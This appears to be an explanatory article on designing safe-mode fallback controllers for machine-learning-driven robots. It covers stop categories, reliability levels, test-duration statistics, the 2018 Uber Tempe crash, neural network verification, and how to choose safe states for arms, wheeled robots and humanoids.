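# Safe-mode fallbacks for robots controlled by machine learning

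## What a safe mode is, and how a learned robot is controlled

A safe mode is a simple, restricted way of operating that a machine switches to when people can no longer rely on its normal control. In a robot that runs on machine learning, the normal control is a trained neural network. In safe mode, a second, much simpler controller takes over and brings the robot to a condition where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. For many robots that means standing still, but some robots need to do something else to be safe, so an off switch isn't always enough.

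The idea comes from machines with no learned parts. A satellite in trouble drops its schedule of tasks and may fall back on a cruder way of steering that keeps its solar panels facing the sun, as the Air Force Safety Center's *Self aid in space* describes. Space telescopes also point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions, according to Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*. Factory machines have emergency stops, and small drones have failsafes that typically fly the drone home or land it when the radio link drops. Fighter aircraft have a version too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016 and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled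 up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A learned robot needs the same arrangement, with its learned controller in place of the pilot as the unreliable part.

A satellite can stay in safe mode for days while engineers decide what to do, but a robot that works among people has far less time and may stop in somebody's way.

### The layers of a robot controller

The example throughout is an invented wheeled robot with one arm that fetches boxes in a warehouse where people also work. It drives at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, and has good brakes that can stop it in 0.3 seconds, over about 15 cm. In a worked example, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a gentler deceleration, which would stop the same robot in half a second.

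A learned policy moves both the wheels and the arm. It is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into robot motions. The warehouse robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that works from camera images and language instructions (*Act on the Low Frequencies*, 2026). When a worker asks for the blue box from the second shelf, the network outputs motions that should fetch it. The network learned to do this from its training data, mostly recordings of people steering robots through similar tasks, rather than from a hand-written rule about boxes or shelves.

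The network usually outputs a position, either a set of joint angles or a location and orientation for the gripper. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put the usual rate at 5 to 50 positions a second. Some designs split the learned part into two networks. *NebulaVLA* (2026), for example, has a planning network that runs about ten times a second and a smaller action network that runs about twenty times a second.

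A conventional joint controller, which uses no machine learning, runs below the policy. Up to a thousand times a second, it compares each joint's position with the policy's target and converts the difference into a torque (a turning force) using a fixed formula. Faster loops below it set the current in each motor. The lowest layer is the motor drives, the electronics that power the motors. A safety circuit can switch the drives off whatever the software commands, and everything else in a safe mode depends on this.

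The joint controller is conventional and well understood, but it does not protect people from a bad policy. It moves the robot toward whatever position it receives. If the policy picks a target on the far side of someone's hand, the controller responds to the hand as it would to a stiff drawer. As Zhang and Deng point out, it pushes harder as the position error grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

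### Action chunks

Large networks are too slow to compute joint targets one at a time. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, but joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The policy therefore usually outputs a short sequence of motions at once, called an action chunk. Chunks commonly last between half a second and two seconds, and the robot can execute one while the network computes the next.

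For this to run smoothly a chunk has to last at least as long as the computation. Yang and colleagues write the condition as

H / f ≥ T

where H is the number of motions in the chunk, f the number executed per second and T the time the network needs. The warehouse robot's chunks last one second. At 20 motions a second that makes 20 motions, and if the network needs 0.3 seconds, six would be enough to bridge the gap. When a chunk is too short the robot jerks or stalls. Jerks can also appear where two chunks meet, since nothing forces the new one to agree with the old.

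The drawback of chunking is that the robot executes motions it chose some time ago. Suppose the network takes a camera image and computes for 0.3 seconds, and the robot then drives for one second on the result. If someone steps into the aisle just after the camera takes that image, the first chunk that could respond to them begins 1.3 seconds later. By then the robot has covered 1.3 metres, and it needs another 15 cm to brake. If something other than the network had triggered the brakes the moment the person appeared, the robot would have travelled only 15 cm.

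A designer can shrink the gap by executing only the first part of each chunk, but this requires calling the network more often. The gap never closes completely, because the network always needs time to compute. So whatever stops this robot for a pedestrian has to act below the policy and be able to interrupt a chunk halfway through.

### The parts of a safe mode, and three ways to stop

Hobbs and colleagues describe the general arrangement as always having a "plan B". A monitor checks the robot or the policy's output, and if it raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. This controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. It brings the robot to a safe state, one in which the risk to people is acceptable. The best-known version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture.

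Whether a state is safe depends on the robot's situation. A stationary arm is acceptable in an empty aisle, but less so when it is holding a 15 kg box over someone's feet or its gripper is pinning someone against a shelf. Writing "stop" in the specification is therefore not enough to define a safe state.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out for that company's robot arms.

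Stop category 0, the crudest stop, cuts the power at once and depends on the fewest working parts. Makers of motor drives provide it as a function called "safe torque off", which SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches to category 0. But the machine's motion is uncontrolled as it stops. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A machine without strong brakes coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area until it has stopped.

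A category 1 stop brakes the arm under power and then cuts the power, so the arm can stay on its path while it slows. On ABB's IRC5 controller, the motors do the braking and the power goes off after about one second, according to the product manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop* on ManualsLib.

A category 2 stop brakes the robot and leaves its motors powered. In the resulting safe state, called hold position, the robot stands still with its motors on while a monitor checks that it isn't moving. The check matters because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets the safety requirements for machinery sold in the EU, requires that a stopped part either cannot drift from its stopping position or does no harm if it drifts. An arm that holds up a box by motor power alone meets this requirement only while its controller works.

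The red emergency button differs from a safe mode, which has to work when nobody is watching. The button triggers a category 0 or category 1 stop, but only if a person sees the trouble and presses it in time. An ABB safety manual, *Robot stopping functions* on ManualsLib, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards.

The warehouse robot is an easy case in one respect, because it has wheels and stays upright with the power off. A humanoid falls when its power is cut, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The same EU regulation requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, which is much harder to achieve on two legs than on a wheeled base.

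### Which failures call for a safe mode

Robots with learned policies fail often, but most of these failures don't require a safe mode. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a grasp unsuited to the cup, or moved too late. In each case, the cup is still on the table and nobody is hurt, so the robot can try again or ask for help. If it went into safe mode after every missed grasp, it would get little work done, and someone would eventually be tempted to disable the safe mode.

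Whether a robot endangers people has little to do with whether it completes its task. The warehouse robot might deliver every box on time while swinging its arm past people's heads. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (October 2026), a survey, makes this point about robots in general and counts safe termination among the proper outcomes of a task. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to define task success and safety violations separately before testing, and to release a policy only if it passes on both. The physical dangers are familiar from older machines. In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists arms that strike people or trap them against other equipment, and mobile robots that drive into workers.

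A robot can also lose something it depends on, such as a camera, a joint sensor, the computer that runs the policy or the wireless link to a remote operator. OSHA notes that a malfunctioning component can cause an unexpected movement or change of speed even on a robot that has safety functions. If the warehouse robot's main computer crashes halfway through a chunk and the lower controller already holds the whole chunk, half a second of motions remains. After that, the arm probably holds its last position, but the wheels' last command may have been a speed, in which case the base keeps rolling. Someone must decide in advance what the robot does when commands stop arriving. Yang and colleagues propose giving each policy output an expiry time, after which the fallback takes over.

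Only danger to a person and the loss of a needed component or link always require a safe mode. After such a loss, the robot may no longer be able to detect whether it is endangering anyone, so waiting for proof of danger makes no sense.

A harmless failure can become dangerous during a single attempt, though. If a gripper misses its box and jams against a shelf upright, the result is only a failed grasp until the joint controller, pushing harder and harder, starts to tip the shelf. A monitor that is good at detecting failed tasks may also be poor at detecting danger, or the other way round, so a report that a monitor catches 90% of failures is hard to interpret without knowing which kind were counted.

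### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers call a function a safety function if its failure would raise the risk of injury, and the EU regulation defines the term in much the same way. Stopping the base when someone comes within a metre is a safety function, but fetching a blue box is not, because failing to fetch it puts no one in more danger.

Each safety function needs a stated reliability, which for machinery is usually given as a performance level (PL) from ISO 13849-1. There are five levels, and Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the hourly rates of dangerous failure in the first two columns below. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the safety function unable to protect anyone.

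| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Older documents call the hourly figure a probability, while the revised standard calls it an average frequency. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says the change makes no technical difference.

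The grade a function needs depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. Designers calculate the grade it achieves separately. According to DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), that grade depends on how long the components last, how well the system's self-tests find faults, and whether the circuit still works after one part has failed. If the achieved grade is lower than the required one, the design has to change.

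Robot makers commonly build their stop functions to performance level d (PL d). At the highest failure rate PL d allows, the stop function of a robot running day and night would fail dangerously about once every 114 years. A fleet of a thousand such robots would have one such failure about every six weeks. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because they cause harm only if someone needs the stop before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

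These hourly rates describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Faults in the design from the start are a separate category, and DGUV says software accounts for a large share of them. The standard addresses these faults with rules for writing and testing software, which are stricter for higher grades. A learned policy's failures fit poorly into either category. When the policy steers the gripper into a shelf, every component may be working properly, and there may be no identifiable mistake in the code.

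## Why the learned controller must not be the only one

If a robot's only controller is its learned policy, the policy has to serve as the safety function, because nothing else keeps the arm away from people. To meet PL d, it would have to fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. Its developers would have no practical way to show this by testing, though some policy may well be that reliable. The fault that makes a policy act wrongly can also keep it from raising an alarm.

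### How long a test has to run

Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

Butler and Finelli derive this formula for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software faults are present from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If each input has the same small chance of triggering a failure, the failures follow this formula.

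A clean test can't show that λ is zero, but it can rule out high values. If a clean run of T hours would have had less than a 5% chance at some failure rate, then the clean run is good evidence against that rate. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence

λ < 3 / T

Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours requires T to be three million hours, or about 342 years for one robot running day and night. The robot also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A robot with a rate of exactly one failure per million hours has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and even one that is ten times better has a 26% chance of failing at least once. After a single failure the bound rises to about 4.7/T, so the test has to run for 4.7 million hours.

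By the same rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly that of human drivers in the US, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on research at the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about twelve and a half years. The research itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

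Robots have far less experience than that. Agility Robotics says its humanoid, Digit, has worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* and The Robot Report. If none of those hours contained a dangerous failure, the rate would be below about 4.6 per 100,000 hours. That limit is 46 times the highest rate PL d allows and falls in PL a, the lowest grade. The total also doesn't show how many dangerous failures occurred, and there may be no record of some, such as an arm swinging through an empty aisle at head height.

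A larger fleet shortens testing. A thousand robots running day and night would log three million hours in about four months. Testing is therefore more feasible than in aviation, where Butler and Finelli's target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and testing 10,000 copies of the system at once would still take 114 years. But the robots would have to work among people for those four months before anyone knew whether they were safe enough to do so, and their software would have to stay the same throughout. If the maker released a new version every month, each version would log 720,000 hours, and even a month without failures would only put an upper bound of about four per million hours on the failure rate.

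Statisticians have built models that predict a repaired program's reliability from the failures of its earlier versions. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their fitted curve reaches one failure per million hours after 17 repairs, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 600,000 hours to appear. Extrapolating this way saves a good deal of testing, but only if the trend continues far beyond the data. It also assumes that engineers fix bugs one at a time, whereas they usually retrain a learned policy, which changes the whole network and can bring back an old failure.

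The rule also applies only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. A policy's perfect record in one well-lit warehouse is much weaker evidence of how it will perform in a dim one with different shelves.

These problems count less against the fallback controller because it only has to work when the policy needs rescuing. If that happens once every hundred hours, a fallback that fails once in 10,000 rescues gives one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can show the one-in-10,000 rate with 30,000 failure-free trials, which take 500 hours at one staged emergency a minute. Butler and Finelli noticed the same effect in systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day instead of ten a second, their aviation target needs 16 months of tests rather than a million years. They set such systems aside because flight control isn't one, but their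 result applies to a fallback.

The calculation depends on staging realistic emergencies. It also fails if whatever defeats the policy tends to defeat the fallback at the same moment.

### Backups that share a fault

One might use a second learned policy as the backup, or have three of them vote. Butler and Finelli analyze voting among ordinary programs. Suppose each of three programs runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance that two or more fail together within an hour is about one in a hundred million if they fail independently, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they don't.

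Programs written by different people do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than would be expected from independent failures. Tests can easily miss this problem in reliable systems. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that joint failures are not a concern. Two policies trained on the same recordings seem at least as likely to fail in the same situations as two programs written from the same specification.

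Relying on a policy's own confidence is a more extreme version of this. The network computes its confidence from the same camera image as the motion, and often in many of the same layers. Suppose a worker in a brown coat crouches among the boxes, and the early layers represent the worker as another box. Because of that mistake, the later layers plan a path that would be safe next to a box but is dangerous next to a person, and they may well give it a confidence score too high to trigger an alarm.

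The policy's confidence can still serve as an early warning, since it may drop when a scene is unfamiliar. But designers should not depend on it to drop when the policy misidentifies what is in front of the robot, which is when a warning matters most. A laser scanner avoids this particular mistake because it can measure the distance to an object half a metre ahead without identifying it as a worker or a box.

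### Inputs chosen to cause failure

The 3/T rule assumes that failures occur by chance, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause them.

Such inputs exist even for networks that engineers have trained to resist them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several such image classifiers. One of them labels 83.5% of a set of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verification program proved that the label stays correct as long as no pixel changes by more than two of its 255 brightness steps. The program ran out of time on another 6.6%. That leaves about 11% of photographs where the network labels the original correctly but mislabels some nearly identical copy.

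This doesn't show how easily someone could misdirect a robot. Changing individual pixels requires access to the camera feed, and it's harder to get the same effect by placing an object in front of the lens. A wrong label also doesn't necessarily cause a dangerous motion. But good performance on ordinary images doesn't guarantee good performance on images chosen to cause errors. A VLA also acts on language, so an attacker could target the instruction as well. A fallback that uses neither the camera image nor the instruction can't be attacked through them.

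### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

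| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
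| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert to operator; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors on Uber's car detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

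Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

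If the brakes had reached the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it identified the emergency, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. The 17 mph figure is idealised, since brakes take a moment to build up force and Uber also capped how abruptly the software could apply them.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed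 perfect sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The case is also only partial evidence about learned controllers, because the rules for discarding the track and delaying the brakes were design decisions rather than something a network had learned. Volvo's system would also have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency, which means much of the difference came from what each system did next.

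Even so, the crash is a clear example of an alarm that depends on the system it is meant to check. Uber's system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. It could identify an emergency only through its own classification and predicted path, and both were wrong until the last 1.2 seconds. Volvo's braking also had to recognise pedestrians, so it wasn't simple, but it didn't rely on Uber's classification. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's braking run alongside its own system, which suggests that the conflict between the two had been solvable before the crash.

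### When the fallback does harm

Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable, because a car that brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it is at risk of being hit. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. We can't tell from these figures how many of the stops were needless, since cars waiting at traffic lights get hit too.

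How much a needless stop matters depends on the robot. At walking pace, the warehouse robot usually loses a few seconds, unless a forklift is close behind, but a needless stop at 45 mph can kill someone. So a designer has to choose carefully what triggers the fallback and what it does next, which won't always be to brake as hard as possible. The risk of false alarms is a reason to design the fallback better, not to leave it out. In Tempe, Uber dealt with that risk by weakening its own emergency braking while Volvo's was switched off, which left a distracted person as the only backup.

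A second objection is that a simple fallback may detect less than the learned stack, as Volvo's system would have in Tempe. Uber's radar detected the woman from roughly 110 metres away, whereas in simulation Volvo's system identified her as being on a collision course at 50 metres. Volvo had also designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. Volvo's system still detected enough, because it only had to brake for something directly ahead.

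I would be wrong to conclude that a limited view never matters, though.

A fallback that relies on a scanner at shin height will detect a worker's legs but not a head leaning into the path of the arm. If only the learned system can detect the head, the fallback offers no protection. This limits the case for a second controller, which covers only the hazards that its own sensors register. The designer has to address the rest by adding a sensor, slowing the robot down or keeping people away.

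### Proving that a network is safe

Testing might matter less if engineers could prove that a network behaves properly. A verification program takes a network, a range of inputs and a required property of the output. It searches for either a proof that the property holds for every input in the range or a counterexample. The leading programs calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for the values inside the network, layer by layer. If the final limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each one, which can take a very long time.

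Neural network verification has a growing yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 results cover 13 programs and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A Stony Brook University team came close behind with Vibecheck, which it produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

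The networks in the competition vary enormously in size, as Ladner and colleagues list them:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 6 |
| Safety in small control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Turn advice to keep aircraft from colliding | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
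| Image classification with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Many VLAs have billions of parameters, far more than even the largest of these networks. The networks that control something are much smaller still. Most VLAs are built on transformers, but the competition's image classification problems include transformers only in a version that its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow.

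Size may be an easier problem than deciding what to prove, because the programs are improving quickly. Nobody can write "the arm never hits a person" as a statement about pixels, because nobody has a formula that describes every image containing a person. Most of the image problems therefore cover only whether the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. In one set meant for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind can't show that the robot will recognise someone in an unfamiliar coat.

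The aircraft-taxiing problem partly avoids this with a second network, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and feeds it to the controller. A proof can then refer to the aircraft's position instead of to pixels, but it covers only the images that the second network can generate.

Verification programs have bugs, too. The competition recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the program in fourth place.

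None of this yet removes the need for a fallback behind a large policy, but the fallback could itself be a small neural network, provided that someone has proved the properties that people's safety depends on. In the small control tasks, a proof can cover every state within set limits and show that the system, once safe, stays safe, which is close to what a fallback needs.

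## Choosing the state the robot falls back to

A fallback controller that works perfectly can still leave someone in danger if it brings the robot to the wrong state. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and wants automation teams to define approved exits in advance. Some factories already have partial lists of these exits, because the control standards PackML and ISA-88 define machine states for packaging lines and batch processes. Engineers still have to check that the lists cover what the robot does.

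### Working through the hazards

A fallback controller has four basic options. It can freeze the robot in place, let it go limp so that neither motors nor brakes resist movement, retreat to somewhere safer, or carry on slowly. A designer can take each hazard in turn and ask what would happen under each option. For the warehouse robot, part of the answer looks like this:

| Situation | Freeze | Go limp | Retreat | Carry on slowly |
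|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps in front of the moving base | Stops in 15 cm | Rolls on into them | May back into someone else | Hits them, less hard |
| The gripper pins a forearm against a shelf | Pressure stays | Pressure drops, but the arm sags | Pressure ends, unless a sleeve has caught | Pressure may rise |
| The arm holds a 15 kg box above someone | Safe while grip and power last | Box comes down on them | Safe if the path is clear | Depends on the policy |
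| The robot stands across a fire exit | Exit stays blocked | People may be able to push it aside | Exit clears | Exit clears, perhaps late |
| The laser scanner fails | Safe in most places | Safe on a level floor with the arm down | Drives without detecting people | Drives without detecting people |

No option is acceptable in every row. Freezing does best overall, which is why it's the usual default, but it doesn't help the person whose arm is stuck. Retreating does, and it also clears the exit, but it's among the worst choices when the scanner has failed.

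A good way to choose the fallback is to strike out every cell that could lead to a serious injury, and then rank what remains by how few parts have to work. Freezing ranks above retreating because it doesn't need a map, a clear path or a view of what is behind the robot. Scoring every cell and picking the column with the best average would be a mistake. People step in front of the base every day but may get pinned only once in several years, so an average would hide the pinning.

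The designer also has to consider which situations the robot can tell apart. A robot with force sensors in its joints may be able to tell a pinned forearm from an empty aisle and respond differently to each. Without such sensors, it has to respond the same way to both, so the designer must either choose a response that is tolerable in both situations or prevent one of them, for instance by limiting how hard the arm can push.

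### The usual choice for each machine

| Machine | Usual safe state | What it depends on | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Hold position, or power off with the brakes closed | Brakes; for hold position, also power and joint sensors | The arm is pressing on someone, or its load is slipping |
| Wheeled robot | Stopped with the wheel brakes on | Brakes and enough grip on the floor | It blocks an exit, or a forklift is close behind |
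| Humanoid | Sitting or crouching, then power off | Power, balance and working legs until it is down | Someone is close enough for it to fall or sit on |
| Drone | A short hover, then a flight home or a landing | Battery, motors and a good position estimate | People are below, or the position estimate is wrong |
| Driverless car | Stopped out of traffic | Brakes, steering and a view of the surroundings | Someone is under the car, or there is nowhere to pull over |

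The main difference between these machines is whether they stay put without power. An arm with good brakes does, and so does a wheeled robot. A humanoid or a drone needs energy and a working controller to reach its safe state. If a drone's motors stop 30 metres up, it hits the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. The fallback controller for such a machine has to fly or balance it, so it can't just be a switch that cuts the power.

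### Hold position

In hold position, the joint controllers keep running with fixed targets. A monitor compares each joint's measured position with the position where it stopped. IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in motor drives, calls this a safe operating stop. If a joint moves beyond a set tolerance, the drive cuts the power and the brakes close. A tolerance of half a degree at the shoulder allows the end of an 80 cm arm to move about 7 mm.

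Holding position keeps the arm from sagging, maintains a vacuum gripper's suction, and lets the robot resume work quickly. However, it relies on more parts working than a power cut does, which is a reason not to use it everywhere.

Using the motors to hold the arm still takes power for as long as the hold lasts. It also requires working joint sensors, because a monitor with a stuck sensor would register a falling arm as stationary. Designers usually guard against this by measuring each joint twice and treating any disagreement as a failure. The arm still needs brakes, because the monitor can respond to a drifting joint only by cutting the power. On most robot arms, a spring closes the brake and an electric current holds it open, so the brake closes when the power fails. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close, an arm in free fall drops about 5 cm in that time.

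Holding position can do the most direct harm when the arm is already touching someone. Suppose the gripper is pressing a worker's forearm against a shelf with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load, and the policy's last target is beyond the forearm. If the fallback controller freezes that target, the joint controller keeps pushing just as hard until the hold ends.

The obvious correction is to make the arm's present position the new target. The compressed flesh then pushes the arm back a little, and the force that remains is

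F × K / (K + k)

where F is the original force, K the stiffness of the arm and k the stiffness of the forearm. Take 40 newtons per millimetre for the forearm. A soft arm with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre would then leave 11 newtons, which is uncomfortable at worst. A stiff arm at 400 newtons per millimetre would leave 91. Many joint controllers also add a correction that grows until the arm is exactly on target, and this would bring back nearly all of the original 100.

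Cutting the power doesn't free the worker either, because the brakes then close and hold the arm even more stiffly. Someone would have to release the brakes by hand, and the arm may then drop. Any site that relies on hold position or brakes therefore needs someone nearby who knows how to free a trapped worker and can reach the brake release.

A load can also move while the arm holding it is stationary. A box may slide out of the gripper while every joint stays within tolerance, so the position monitor never raises an alarm. A 15 kg box lands with about 177 joules of energy if it falls 1.2 metres, but only 15 joules if it falls 10 cm. Lowering the load before holding still may therefore improve safety more than anything else the fallback controller does, provided nobody is underneath. If the load is hot, the arm may have to put it somewhere specific, since a pan of molten metal is dangerous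 wherever it stops and gets harder to handle as it cools.

The last problem is where the robot stops. A robot in hold position can block a doorway, and because its wheels are locked, people may not be able to push it aside in a fire. Designers can mark doorways and escape routes on the robot's map as places where it must never stop if it can still move. That doesn't help if the robot fails while crossing one, so the base also needs wheel brakes that a person can release without tools.

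### A softer hold

A compliant hold lets a person with a pinned forearm push the robot's arm away. The motors support the weight of the arm and its load but resist other movement only weakly. With a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, moving the arm 5 cm takes 25 newtons, which most adults can manage with one hand. At 5 newtons per millimetre, it would take 250 newtons.

The drawback is that the controller has to know what the arm is carrying, because an arm soft enough for a person to escape also moves when the weight estimate is wrong. Suppose the 15 kg box slips out while the motors are still compensating for its weight. They now push upward with 147 newtons too much. The stiffer of these two arms would rise about 3 cm before settling, but the softer one would rise about 29 cm and could hit somebody in the face. If the controller underestimates a load, the arm sinks instead.

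A compliant hold also requires good estimates of joint forces and a model of the arm's weight in every posture, so engineers have much more to check than with a fixed target. It makes sense as a response to contact when the gripper is empty or holds a load of known weight, but it is less suitable as the default for a robot that picks up whatever it is told to.

Cutting the power still works when the joint sensors, the computer and the battery have all failed. But the arm may sag before the brakes close, a vacuum gripper eventually drops its load, and anyone the arm has pinned stays pinned. A designer might reasonably use hold position for most alarms, a compliant hold after contact, and a power cut when the other two are unavailable.

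Retreating a short distance is another way to relieve pressure. Backing up along the path the arm has just taken is likely to be safer than following a new path computed by the policy or a planner, because the arm moves through space that was empty a moment ago. Backing up can still injure someone if the gripper has closed on a hand or caught a sleeve.

### Robots that fall over

None of the holds for an arm carries over directly to a robot on two legs. If a walking humanoid locks its joints in mid-stride, it topples, and it collapses if it loses power. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that after a catastrophic failure a machine of that size could trap whatever is underneath it. If it fell like a rigid pole pivoting at the feet, the top of its head would hit the floor at

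√(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. That gives 6.9 m/s, or about 15 mph. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and hips and land differently, but anyone within about 1.6 metres could be in its way.

Agility Robotics learned how much the choice of stop matters while developing several generations of its humanoid, Digit. According to the company's own account, *Built for the Real World*, the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop as a safety function. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when communication between the two failed, which created a risk the company hadn't accounted for.

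Factory machines are normally designed to stop when they lose a safety signal, which suits machines that can lose power without harm. Under the same rule, a brief radio problem would make Digit fall, so the link to the external controller, which was meant to make the robot safer, would add a new risk of injury.

Agility next moved the protection on board by installing a safety PLC, a certified industrial computer that runs only safety functions. It could step in if Digit's main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the PLC's reliability as PL d. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which Digit performs on command or when communication fails. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without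 falling over. A category 1 stop still ends with the power off, so this works only if Digit finishes in a posture it can hold without its motors.

Agility didn't think these changes were enough to let people work beside the robot, and kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers. The barriers were expensive for customers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

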